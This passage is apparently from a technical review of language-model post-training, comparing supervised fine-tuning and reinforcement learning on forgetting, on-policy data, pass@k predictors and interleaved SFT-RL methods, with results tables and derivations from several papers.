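Models trained with REINFORCE often learned less than those trained with SFT, which could by itself explain why they forgot less. But on Countdown, Qwen learned slightly more with REINFORCE than with SFT and lost nothing on other tasks, whereas with SFT it lost 29 points. So GRPO's way of computing advantages can't be what protects earlier skills. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval.

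Some of the skills that seem lost may only be suppressed. After SFT on Countdown, the larger Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%; after RL it was 42.0%. A model could score zero either because it can no longer write useful answers or because it treats every request as an arithmetic puzzle.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether divergence from the initial model predicts forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues had found, but the correlation was only 0.52. When Qwen 1.5B was trained on MMLU, Self-SFT caused about a third as much divergence as SFT on the larger model's responses (3.0 against 9.2) but slightly more forgetting. The correlation deserves some caution because it pools tasks whose divergences differ greatly in scale. Those of the SFT runs on Countdown were around 800 to 1,250, compared with 3 to 61 on the other two tasks.

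### Forward and reverse KL with two bell curves

The advantage of RL looks surprising. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the target policy, while RL minimises the reverse. The forward divergence penalises omissions more heavily, so one might expect SFT to preserve more of the model's earlier skills.

Chen and colleagues examined this puzzle with a policy that outputs a single number. Their target is a mixture of two bell curves:

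$$\pi^*(y) = 0.75\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,-3,\,1) + 0.25\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,3.5,\,0.7),$$

where the numbers after the semicolon are the mean and the standard deviation. The curve on the left represents existing knowledge and the one on the right the new task. The researchers measured retention by how much the policy overlapped the left curve.

The policy first had only one curve, centred at −3.2. With either loss, it had to move away from the old task to learn the new one. By the time overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, the forward-KL version had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve and the reverse-KL version had lost 0.70. The forward-KL version, which is the analogue of SFT, therefore forgot slightly less, as is usually expected.

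The result changed when the policy started with two curves, a large one at −3.5 and a small one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the small curve to the right and left the large one almost intact. Forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap for the same gain. Its training data came only from the new task, so it could fit that data partly by shifting probability away from the old curve. Reverse KL used samples from the policy itself. At the start, three quarters of them fell under the old curve, where the policy already roughly matched the target and little needed correcting.

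A lower learning rate preserved the old curve under forward KL, but the policy then failed to learn the new task. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the researchers increased the distance between the small curve and its target from 3 to between 4 and 6. RL may therefore protect earlier skills less when a new task is very unlike anything the model already does.

The analogy with language models is loose because the toy policy has no prompts. In the simulation, old behaviour keeps appearing among the samples. A language model doesn't write essays during RL on maths problems, so nothing in its samples directly maintains its essay writing. The simulation shows that mode-seeking training doesn't have to erase old behaviour, but it can't explain why RL on one kind of prompt leaves responses to another kind unchanged.

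### Why self-generated data go stale

The poor results of Self-SFT make sense once the model starts to change. Let $S$ be the set of correct responses to a prompt, $\pi_\theta(S)$ the model's success rate and $q$ the distribution of correct responses in the dataset. The average direction of an SFT update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(S) \;-\; \nabla_\theta\,\text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S)\big).$$

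The first term raises the success rate. The second pulls the model towards the particular mixture of correct responses in the dataset.

When the responses are freshly sampled, $q$ matches the model's own mixture and the second term is zero on average. After some updates, the model's mixture no longer matches the fixed dataset, so the second term starts to pull the model back towards the old mixture. Once the model solves a prompt every time, the first term vanishes and only the second remains. With four saved responses per prompt, further training mainly teaches the model to reproduce those four texts. Repeated passes also reinforce the same sampling accidents, such as the absence of answer B, whereas fresh samples would tend to average them out.

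Data can thus come from the model itself and still be off-policy for most of the SFT phase. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying when the model wrote its responses:

| Training | When the model wrote the responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-SFT | Once, before training | Severe forgetting |
| Iterative-SFT | At the start of each pass | Mild or no forgetting |
| SFT on RL traces | Throughout an earlier GRPO run | Slightly more forgetting than GRPO and slightly smaller gains |
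| GRPO | At every step | Least forgetting |

The tests of Iterative-SFT used the two Qwen models and measured retention with IFEval and MMLU. Training continued until accuracy on the trained task matched that of ordinary SFT, so the better retention didn't come from learning less of the new task. Generating new data once per pass was enough to preserve the earlier skills better, and it takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

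In a cycle, engineers could apply this by dividing the SFT phase into rounds and sampling new trajectories before each one. When an agent's trajectories take a long time to generate, traces recorded during RL are an attractive alternative because they already exist. These traces come from a succession of policies, starting with the model that entered RL, so they are probably better suited to restarting from that model than to training the RL checkpoint further.

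*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same idea to old tasks. The latest checkpoint answers a small number of old prompts, and its high-reward responses are added to the SFT data for the next task. Replaying the checkpoint's low-scoring responses worked less well than replaying the original examples.

### Mixing responses from several checkpoints

A single SFT run can also supply responses from different points in training, without a reward model or answer checker. In *TMS* (trajectory-mixed supervision), Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) first run ordinary SFT and save ten evenly spaced checkpoints. Each checkpoint answers every training prompt. They then train a new copy of the starting model on a mixture of 75% checkpoint responses and 25% original reference responses.

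The comparison included Self-SFT, which imitates the starting model, and "Final-SFT", which imitates the end point of the first SFT run. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, which was one of the training tasks, and on two tests that the researchers never used for training:

| Training | MATH | ARC-Challenge (science) | HotpotQA (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 80.5 | 53.6 |
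| SFT | 80.3 | 42.7 | 24.1 |
| Self-SFT | 77.4 | 51.8 | 33.1 |
| Final-SFT | 79.6 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| TMS | 81.1 | 79.2 | 51.7 |
| GRPO | 81.5 | 80.2 | 53.1 |

TMS retained almost as much as GRPO, and the pattern was similar for Qwen 1.5B and Llama 8B. Training on responses from either the start or the end of the SFT run caused heavy forgetting, while training on a mixture of responses from points along the run caused very little. The greater variety of targets may explain part of the difference. Training on ten different responses per prompt, all from the starting model, would help test this.

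Khan and colleagues attribute forgetting under SFT to a mismatch between a changing policy and fixed labels, which they measure by the loss on held-out examples. The timing only partly fits this explanation. In their SFT run on Qwen 1.5B, the held-out loss reached its lowest recorded value at step 1,000 and then rose, but by that step the ARC score had already fallen from 66.9 to 52.3, about two thirds of its total decline. Monitoring for a rise in held-out loss would therefore have detected the forgetting only after most of it had happened.

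Their second explanation is that training on one reference solution suppresses the others. On maths problems, the entropy of the final answers fell from 2.45 to 0.85 after SFT, 1.28 after TMS and 1.35 after GRPO. Some of this reduction is desirable, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. The accompanying coverage figures are hard to interpret because, for SFT, the reported majority-vote accuracy (68.0%) is higher than pass@100 (66.0%), which is impossible if both come from the same responses.

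### The number and source of responses

The experiments so far trained on one or a handful of responses per prompt, whereas an RL run learns from many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether SFT would do better with as much data as RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with GRPO, sampled responses from the resulting model and used them to fine-tune the original base model, which is the restart version of the cycle. They measured transfer to 12 general reasoning tests, so a low score can mean that the model failed to improve rather than that it forgot something.

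With one correct response per prompt, SFT matched RL on maths but did worse on general reasoning. Responses from the RL model transferred better than those from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. A mixture of 70% RL-model examples and 30% Qwen3-14B examples worked best.

The researchers then increased the amount of data to match different aspects of the RL run:

| What the SFT data matched | Number of responses | General reasoning compared with RL |
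|---|---|---|
| Prompts, one correct response each | About 15,000 | Clearly worse |
| Prompts that RL had solved, one correct response each | About 10,000 | Worse, but better than the row above |
| All correct responses in the RL run | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| All responses in the RL run, right or wrong | About 138,000 | Similar or better |

At the largest dataset size, SFT on a mixture of 90% data from the RL model and 10% from Qwen3-14B transferred better than RL itself. SFT's reputation for poor generalisation may therefore be due in large part to small datasets.

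About 98,000 of the responses in the last row had wrong final answers, which raises doubts about the usual practice of filtering such responses out. Hou and colleagues suggest that they still contain useful intermediate steps. They may also help by keeping hard prompts in the dataset. The result concerns transfer from maths to other reasoning, and it would be risky to extend it to cases where a wrong answer is itself harmful.

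Answer format probably explains part of the measured difference in transfer. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2, the RL model 45.7, the model fine-tuned on the RL model's responses 19.4, and the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's responses 1.1. Random guessing would score around 10, so 1.1 suggests the marking program couldn't find an answer in most responses.

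Hou and colleagues also looked for the rare methods that small samples tend to miss. They used a language model to label the solution methods in datasets with one, two, four and eight responses per prompt, and it identified 138 methods. Larger datasets covered more of the rarest methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often, and more often successfully, on general reasoning questions, as we would expect from the example with A and B. However, a method counted as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times, so coverage would rise with the size of the dataset even if every method's share stayed the same. Removing the rare methods from a large dataset would test their importance more directly.

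They make a similar point in theory, using a one-layer network and $K$ correct answers to each question. After SFT, the network handles new problems well if the answers they require make up at least $1/\log K$ of the training data, but succeeds at most half the time if those answers make up less than $1/K$. For 100 answers, the thresholds would be about 22% and 1%, although the theorem applies strictly only when $K$ is very large. In the same model, RL learns all the correct answers equally, which is a more optimistic result than the loss of strategies that Cheng and colleagues observed. The network starts with no preference among the answers, whereas a pretrained model has strong preferences.

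### What the SFT phase leaves for the next RL phase

A good score after SFT doesn't guarantee a good start for RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and compared their maths scores before and after GRPO. In one set of runs on Llama 3 8B, the SFT score accounted for only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

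Repetition was one cause of the mismatch between scores before and after RL. When a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model trained repeatedly on the same examples, its SFT score kept rising for up to four passes, but its score after RL levelled off after two. Eight passes gave a better SFT score than two but a clearly worse score after RL. With Qwen3-4B, additional SFT raised the score before RL but lowered it after RL. Too little repetition could also hurt, since in most experiments one pass over a dataset gave worse results than two passes over half of it, both before and after RL.

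Selecting easy data had a similar effect. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly, but after RL the model performed worse than one trained on a random selection. Short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so selecting them may do little to prepare it for harder problems.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out solutions, which rises when the model begins to memorise its training data. The other is pass@64, which they estimated from 256 responses per problem. If $c$ of $n$ responses are correct, the estimate is

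$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A problem that the model solves in 4 of 256 attempts has a success rate of 1.6%, so it adds almost nothing to the average score. But its pass@64 is 69%. Such problems matter for the next phase because GRPO can still learn from them.

The table shows how well each measure ranked the SFT models by their eventual score after RL, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

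| What varied between SFT runs | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Selection of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Selection of examples | Mistral 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't fairly compare models trained on different kinds of examples, so pass@64 is useful in more cases. All the tests were in maths, and all the SFT data came from stronger models, so these predictors may work differently when the responses come from a model that has already been through RL.

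Another approach changes the SFT loss so that the model keeps exploring. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CurioSFT, which adds a second training target to the usual one by taking the probabilities from a slowly updated copy of the model and flattening them slightly. If the copy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1.5 changes them to about 0.81 and 0.19. The tokens stay in the same order, so the method doesn't rank implausible tokens above plausible ones.

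The amount of flattening depends on the entropy $H_t$ at each token. The intended increase, in nats, is

$$\Delta_t = \frac{0.5}{1 + e^{-2(H_t - 1.2)}}.$$

The increase is about 0.05 for a nearly certain token with an entropy of 0.05, such as a number in a calculation, and about 0.42 for an uncertain token with an entropy of 2, perhaps one that begins a new line of reasoning. Simply rewarding entropy at every token worked less well and slightly lowered scores on general knowledge and science.

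Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then ran GRPO for 500 steps. They also tested three other modified forms of SFT. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks:

| SFT method | Entropy after SFT | Score after SFT | Score after RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 48.5 | 53.7 | 5.2 |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4 | 54.4 | 6.0 |
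| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 6.5 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 6.9 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 7.7 |

CurioSFT raised the post-RL score from 53.7% to 58.7%. Half of that 5-point advantage was already present after SFT, and the other half came from a larger gain during RL. The improvement was smaller on two other models, 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Entropy alone doesn't explain the ranking. GEM preserved the most entropy but finished behind PSFT, whose entropy was almost the same as ordinary SFT's. The untrained base model had an entropy of only 0.15 and yet scored far lower, so more varied output is useful only if enough of the alternatives are sound. The experiment also used another model's solutions, and filtered trajectories from an RL checkpoint are likely to be more uniform. That could make the method more valuable in a cycle of RL and SFT, or leave it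 with less variety to preserve.

In *T²PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models act as agents in simulated environments, then fine-tuned the same models on their high-scoring trajectories before RL. Without this SFT phase, the 4-billion-parameter model's final success rate on WebShop, an online shopping test, was 61.3%, compared with 81.6% with it. Much of the benefit probably came from teaching the agent to write valid actions, because a malformed action wastes a step and gives RL little to learn from.

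More training on the same trajectories kept lowering the SFT loss, but the researchers observed that too much damaged the model's reasoning and hindered the next RL phase. They set a limit of five passes but did not publish scores for longer runs, so it is unclear how quickly the damage sets in. The limit probably also depends on the size and variety of the dataset. Measuring pass@64 at several points in the SFT phase could reveal the damage with less compute than running RL from each checkpoint.

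## Why each phase can undo the other, and whether interleaving them helps

SFT imitates a fixed dataset while RL maximises a reward, so each phase of a cycle could undo part of the one before. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that this always happens, whichever phase comes first. They support the claim with two theorems and an experiment on a small model. The first theorem is sound, but it is about a loss rather than a skill. The second assumes a condition that doesn't hold when the SFT data are the RL model's own successful outputs.

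### RL after SFT

The first theorem starts from a policy $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ that fits its data perfectly, giving each response to a prompt the same probability as the dataset does. RL then maximises a reward on the same kind of prompts, with a penalty $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}})$ for leaving the SFT policy. The optimum is the SFT policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the closed form given earlier. Taking its negative logarithm and averaging over the SFT data gives the old loss plus one extra term:

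$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}} e^{r(x,y)/\beta} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

The extra term can't be negative, because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). It is zero only if all the responses to a given prompt earn the same reward.

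Suppose the data contain two answers to a question in equal proportions, with a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and $\beta = 0.5$. Before RL, the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. RL multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so its probability rises to 0.88 and that of the second falls to 0.12. The loss on the old data is now

$$-\tfrac12 \log 0.881 - \tfrac12 \log 0.119 \approx 1.13.$$

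With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, it would be 5.00.

This result applies to more than RL. A model that fits its data perfectly is at the minimum of the loss, so any change in how it answers those prompts raises the loss, whether the change comes from RL, SFT on other data or random noise. The increase is $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RL}})$, the forward KL from the SFT policy.

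In practice, SFT does not fit its dataset perfectly, so later RL can lower the SFT loss. If the dataset always gives the rewarded answer but the fine-tuned model gives it only 60% of the time, RL with $\beta = 0.5$ raises that probability to 92% and cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.09.

The theorem also matters less in a cycle, where a filter has already removed the wrong responses. If the next RL phase uses the same prompts and the same reward as the filter, every response in the data gets a reward of 1 and the extra term is zero. A conflict arises only when the new reward distinguishes between responses that the filter treated as equal, for example by favouring clearer writing. Engineers often run the next RL phase to make such distinctions.

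Even when the loss rises, the model may not have lost a skill. If the second answer in the example is wrong, RL has raised accuracy from 50% to 88%. If both answers are right, the model now uses one valid method less often, which matters more.

Loss and accuracy diverge in real training as well. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* studies models learning a card game in which they combine four numbers to make 24, as in (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test. Between the 50th and 140th SFT checkpoints, the loss on this second test increased, yet accuracy improved. The models misread the face cards more often, which raised the loss, but when they read the cards correctly, they were much more likely to find a valid formula.

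### SFT after RL

For RL followed by SFT, Niu and colleagues first bound how much SFT can add to the reward. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and the average divergence $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RL}})$ is at most $B$, the expected reward can't rise by more than $R\sqrt{2B}$. By the same argument, it can't fall by more than that. With rewards of 1 and −1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.2, or 10 percentage points of accuracy. An SFT phase that keeps the divergence small therefore can't lower the reward much on the prompts RL trained on.

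Their stronger theorem holds that SFT must reduce the expected reward $J$ by some positive amount. Its formal assumption is only that the divergence is neither zero nor infinite:

$$0 < a \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RL}})\right] \le A < \infty.$$

The proof then adds that the RL policy is a local maximum, around which every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RL}})\right]$$

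for some positive $\lambda$. Substituting the SFT policy for $\pi$ gives a drop of at least $a\lambda$. The conclusion follows almost entirely from this second condition, which Niu and colleagues assert without deriving it.

Training on filtered successes is a counterexample. Suppose the RL model solves a prompt 80% of the time, and SFT fits its correct responses exactly. The divergence is $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$, so the formal assumption holds, but the new model always succeeds and the reward rises from 0.8 to 1. The reward could rise because the RL policy was not at a maximum, and few real RL checkpoints are at one.

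The condition fails even when the RL policy is perfect. If every response is already correct, SFT might change only the proportions of different correct answers, which produces a positive divergence and no loss of reward. In general, if a policy's responses earn different rewards, moving probability towards the better ones raises the average reward. If they all earn the same reward, moving probability between them leaves the average unchanged. In both cases, some nearby policy violates the condition. The condition could still hold among the policies that a particular network can represent, but that would need a separate proof.

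The condition does hold exactly, with $\lambda = \beta$, if $J$ includes the KL penalty from the RL phase. But then the reward minus the penalty falls, not necessarily the reward itself. In the example with two answers, SFT on the rewarded answer alone would raise its probability from 0.88 to 1. The reward would rise by 0.12 and the penalty by 0.18, so the combined objective would fall by 0.06 even though the model would be better at the task.

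SFT on filtered successes can still do harm. The counterexample assumes an exact fit to the full distribution of correct responses, and a few samples per prompt can distort that distribution. It also doesn't cover other prompts that depend on the same weights. Alibaba's engineers took Qwen3's reasoning data for SFT from the RL checkpoint itself, and the model's AIME score still fell by about two points in the SFT phase.

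### The experiment on grammatical judgements

Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model. They used CoLA, a collection of 10,657 English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The reward was 1 for the correct label and −1 otherwise.

When GRPO followed two passes of SFT, the loss on held-out SFT examples jumped and eventually exceeded that of the original model. Part of this increase may come from a change in format. The RL reward required a strict format, and the fine-tuned model sometimes wrote its labels differently. Learning a new format raises the loss on the old one even if the model's judgements stay the same. The researchers did not report accuracy for this training order.

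When SFT followed GRPO, the average reward dropped sharply and ended at 0.343, below the original model's 0.385. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 67%, compared with 69% for the original model. The researchers accepted answers in any format here, so formatting is a less likely explanation for the drop.

This second result is evidence that SFT can erase what RL taught, but mismatched objectives can't be the reason. SFT and RL used the same correct labels, so a model that fitted the SFT data perfectly and generalised would have earned the full reward. Overfitting or a loss of useful reasoning before the answer is a more plausible cause. The SFT responses also came from the dataset rather than the RL model. A third run, with SFT on the RL model's own filtered successful responses, would have tested the step that a cycle uses.

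### What RL restores after SFT

If SFT undid RL and RL undid SFT, a cycle would go nowhere. The partial recovery in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* is more encouraging, though it depended on when SFT stopped. These are some of the results, in percent, from GRPO runs that started at 16 different SFT checkpoints of Qwen 2.5 7B on the card game:

| SFT checkpoint | Original rules, before RL | Changed rules, before RL | Changed rules, after RL |
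|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 300 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,300 | 60.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

The test had only 234 problems, so any single row could be noise. The overall pattern is less likely to be noise, because RL improved accuracy under the changed rules when starting from all eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and reduced it when starting from all five later ones.

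The researchers attribute these limits to the balance of rewards, since RL needs a mix of successes and failures. Their main experiment used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PPO, and recovery occurred when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the original rules. The Qwen results fit this only loosely. Checkpoints 300 and 500 had the same accuracy under those rules, yet RL hurt one and helped the other, and recovery had already stopped at about 61%, which is within that range.

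Their explanation also covers problems with several correct solutions. Many hands of cards allow more than one formula, but the SFT loss penalises every formula that isn't in the dataset, including valid ones, while RL rewards all the valid ones. If this explanation is right, the rise in SFT loss that Niu and colleagues describe may even be a sign of recovery, as the model stops favouring the particular solutions it was shown.

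The weights provide some clues to the mechanism. Any weight matrix can be factored into directions (singular vectors) and a strength for each direction (its singular value). Restoring the earlier strengths in a fine-tuned model barely changed accuracy, but restoring some of the earlier directions recovered much of the Llama model's performance under the changed rules, with a smaller effect on the Qwen model. This is one motivation for methods that protect selected weights during SFT, including the weights that matter most to what the model learned from RL.

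The researchers also tested a more realistic sequence, with SFT on Open-R1, a public collection of reasoning solutions, followed by RL on maths with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These are the scores of Qwen 2.5 7B on tests outside maths:

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
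| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

RL recovered 85% of the average drop in test scores, but the recovery was uneven. Instruction following dropped the most and hardly recovered, while scores on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA rose well above their starting points and pulled up the average. A 3-billion-parameter model recovered only 36% of its average drop.

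RL doesn't always restore performance, either. When the researchers ran 400 steps of GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model without SFT first, its GPQA score fell from 33.9 to 15.2 and its safety score from 74.5 to 6.5. Random guessing on GPQA would score about 25, so some of the GPQA drop probably came from answers the grader couldn't read.

These results mean that, in a cycle, scores taken right after SFT exaggerate some losses, as DeepSeek's factual tests also did. They also give a reason to use harder prompts in the next RL phase, because a model fine-tuned on its own successes may solve the old ones too reliably to learn from them.

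### Interleaving as a shorter cycle

Niu and colleagues conclude that engineers should treat SFT and RL as a single optimisation problem. One way to do so is to shorten the phases until SFT and RL alternate every few steps, or to add their losses together in every step:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta),$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is the weight of the SFT loss at step $t$. Neither phase then has time to take the model far before the other corrects it.

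When the RL and SFT objectives conflict, minimising a joint loss leads to a compromise. In the example with two answers, suppose the loss is the negative reward plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the old data. The rewarded answer ends up with a probability of 0.81 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.95 when $\lambda = 0.1$. The other answer keeps some probability only while the SFT term remains. If $\lambda$ falls to zero, as in several published schedules, training ends with an ordinary RL phase, which can drive that answer's probability towards zero.

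The methods differ mainly in how they decide when SFT should count:

- **CHORD** changes the weight over time. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) describes a schedule that lowers the weight of the SFT loss from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, together with a separate weight for each token. A fixed weight could do worse than RL alone, and long expert reasoning helped with maths but could hurt tool use.
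- **SRFT** optimises both losses within each batch.
- **HPT** switches between SFT and GRPO according to how many of the model's sampled responses are correct.
- **ReLIFT** runs RL and inserts a separate SFT step whenever it has collected enough questions that the model can't solve.
- **TSRL** adds an SFT term to the RL update, but only for problems on which every sampled response fails.

The last two make up for GRPO's lack of a learning signal on questions where every response is wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), who introduced ReLIFT in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, first compared SFT and RL on questions of different difficulty. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps with SFT or RL, and sorted 1,000 questions by how many of the original model's eight attempts at each had succeeded. RL did better on the easy and medium questions, where SFT made the model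 fail some that it had previously solved. SFT did better on the questions the original model had never solved.

ReLIFT samples responses for GRPO as usual. If none of the responses to a question is correct, it adds the question and a checked solution from DeepSeek-R1 to a buffer. Once the buffer holds a full batch, the model takes one SFT step on it, with a small entropy bonus. These SFT steps are frequent early in training and become rarer as the model improves.

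Both the choice of questions and the timing mattered. Taking an SFT step after every RL step on the same batch made training collapse. Taking one every eight steps, or filling the buffer with easier questions, gave lower accuracy and longer responses. So very short cycles can be worse than long ones if SFT covers every question.

The SFT examples in ReLIFT also come from a different source than those in a cycle. Rejection sampling can't produce a solution to a question that the model never solves, so a stronger model or a person has to supply one. These examples can extend what the model knows, but they are off-policy, and such data tended to cause more forgetting in the experiments described earlier.

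### Joint methods against a properly trained baseline

ReLIFT, which interleaves RL and SFT, averaged 52.6 on five maths tests and MMLU-Pro, compared with 46.9 for RL alone, 49.0 for SFT alone and 50.8 for the better of two runs of SFT followed by RL. Another group later examined the training software, and its findings cast doubt on this apparent advantage for interleaving.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines in several papers. The more serious one was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, engineers often split a batch into smaller pieces and add up their gradients before updating the weights. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer's data in ordinary computer memory instead of on the GPU, only the first piece's gradients reached the optimizer, so most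 of each batch had no effect on the weights.

The other bug gave every piece equal weight regardless of its length. If one piece contains 100 response tokens and another 900, each token in the shorter piece counts nine times as much as one in the longer piece. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed fix produced most of the gain.

The joint methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug affected only the baselines that they were compared with. With correct SFT, the ranking on maths reversed:

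| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six maths tests | Three science and knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| ReLIFT (rerun) | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| HPT (as published) | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT (as published) | 53.2 | 62.5 |

On the six tests that Ma and colleagues used, correct SFT alone scores 53.8, more than ReLIFT's published 52.6. Much of SRFT's lead over its own SFT baseline came from the baseline's training settings. The baseline used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large as in the other papers, and reproducing those settings lowered the score by 5.5 points. Wang and colleagues' results with CurioSFT also suggest that improving the SFT phase can matter more than merging it with RL.

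The difference was much larger for Llama 3.1 8B, which has seen less maths in pretraining. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7, while the best joint method, HPT, averaged 21.5. After SFT, the model earned about 60% of the possible reward when RL began. With the joint methods, it started near zero and had little to learn from.

SRFT still has the best result outside maths, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach generalises better. The two-phase results also include another recovery. The Qwen model scored 24.6 on GPQA after SFT, no better than guessing, and RL on maths raised that to 40.6.

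### The same comparison in vision-language models

In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of combining the phases in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. They used 34,000 questions with long written solutions. A fine-tuned copy of the same model generated the solutions, and the researchers kept the shortest correct one for each question.

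The two-stage run did four passes of SFT, then RL. The interleaved run applied the SFT loss only to questions for which the model produced no correct response, and the RL loss to all the others. For such questions, the progressive run gave the model a complete written solution at first, then only the beginning of one, and finally nothing. It applied an SFT loss with a weight of 0.2 to the supplied part and an RL loss to whatever the model wrote itself.

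| Training | MathVision (hard maths) | MMStar (mostly perception) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 63.2 | 50.3 |
| SFT | 29.7 | 60.8 | 51.4 |
| RL | 29.0 | 66.5 | 55.1 |
| Two-stage | 29.3 | 60.9 | 51.4 |
| Interleaved | 29.2 | 64.3 | 53.6 |
| Progressive | 29.8 | 65.9 | 54.9 |

Shorter SFT gave better results, but no combination beat RL alone on average. In the two-stage run, RL did not recover the performance that SFT had lost on MMStar, and starting from a single pass of SFT didn't help. The interleaved model scored between SFT and RL, much as one would expect from the joint-loss example.

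SFT served a different purpose here than in the work of Limozin and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Their base models needed to learn how to reason at length. The vision-language model was already instruction-tuned, and many of its test questions required looking carefully at an image rather than reasoning at length. SFT made its responses more than ten times as long, which helped on the hardest questions and hurt on the easy ones. The SFT runs also used LLaMA-Factory, one of the frameworks with the averaging bug, so a corrected baseline might do somewhat better.

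Another experiment resembles the SFT phase of a cycle. Chen and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from the RL model and kept the correct ones, about 230,000. They added long solutions for the questions the model never solved, for a total of 243,000, and ran SFT on the mixture. The average score was 54.0, about a point below the RL model's. But the MMStar score fell from 66.5 to 62.7, and responses on that test grew from 187 tokens to 1,999.

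Only about 5% of the examples came from outside the RL model, but if those were ten times as long as the rest, they would have made up more than a third of the tokens. A run without them would show whether these long solutions alone caused the change in style or SFT on the RL model's own responses also contributed.

### Interleaving and earlier skills

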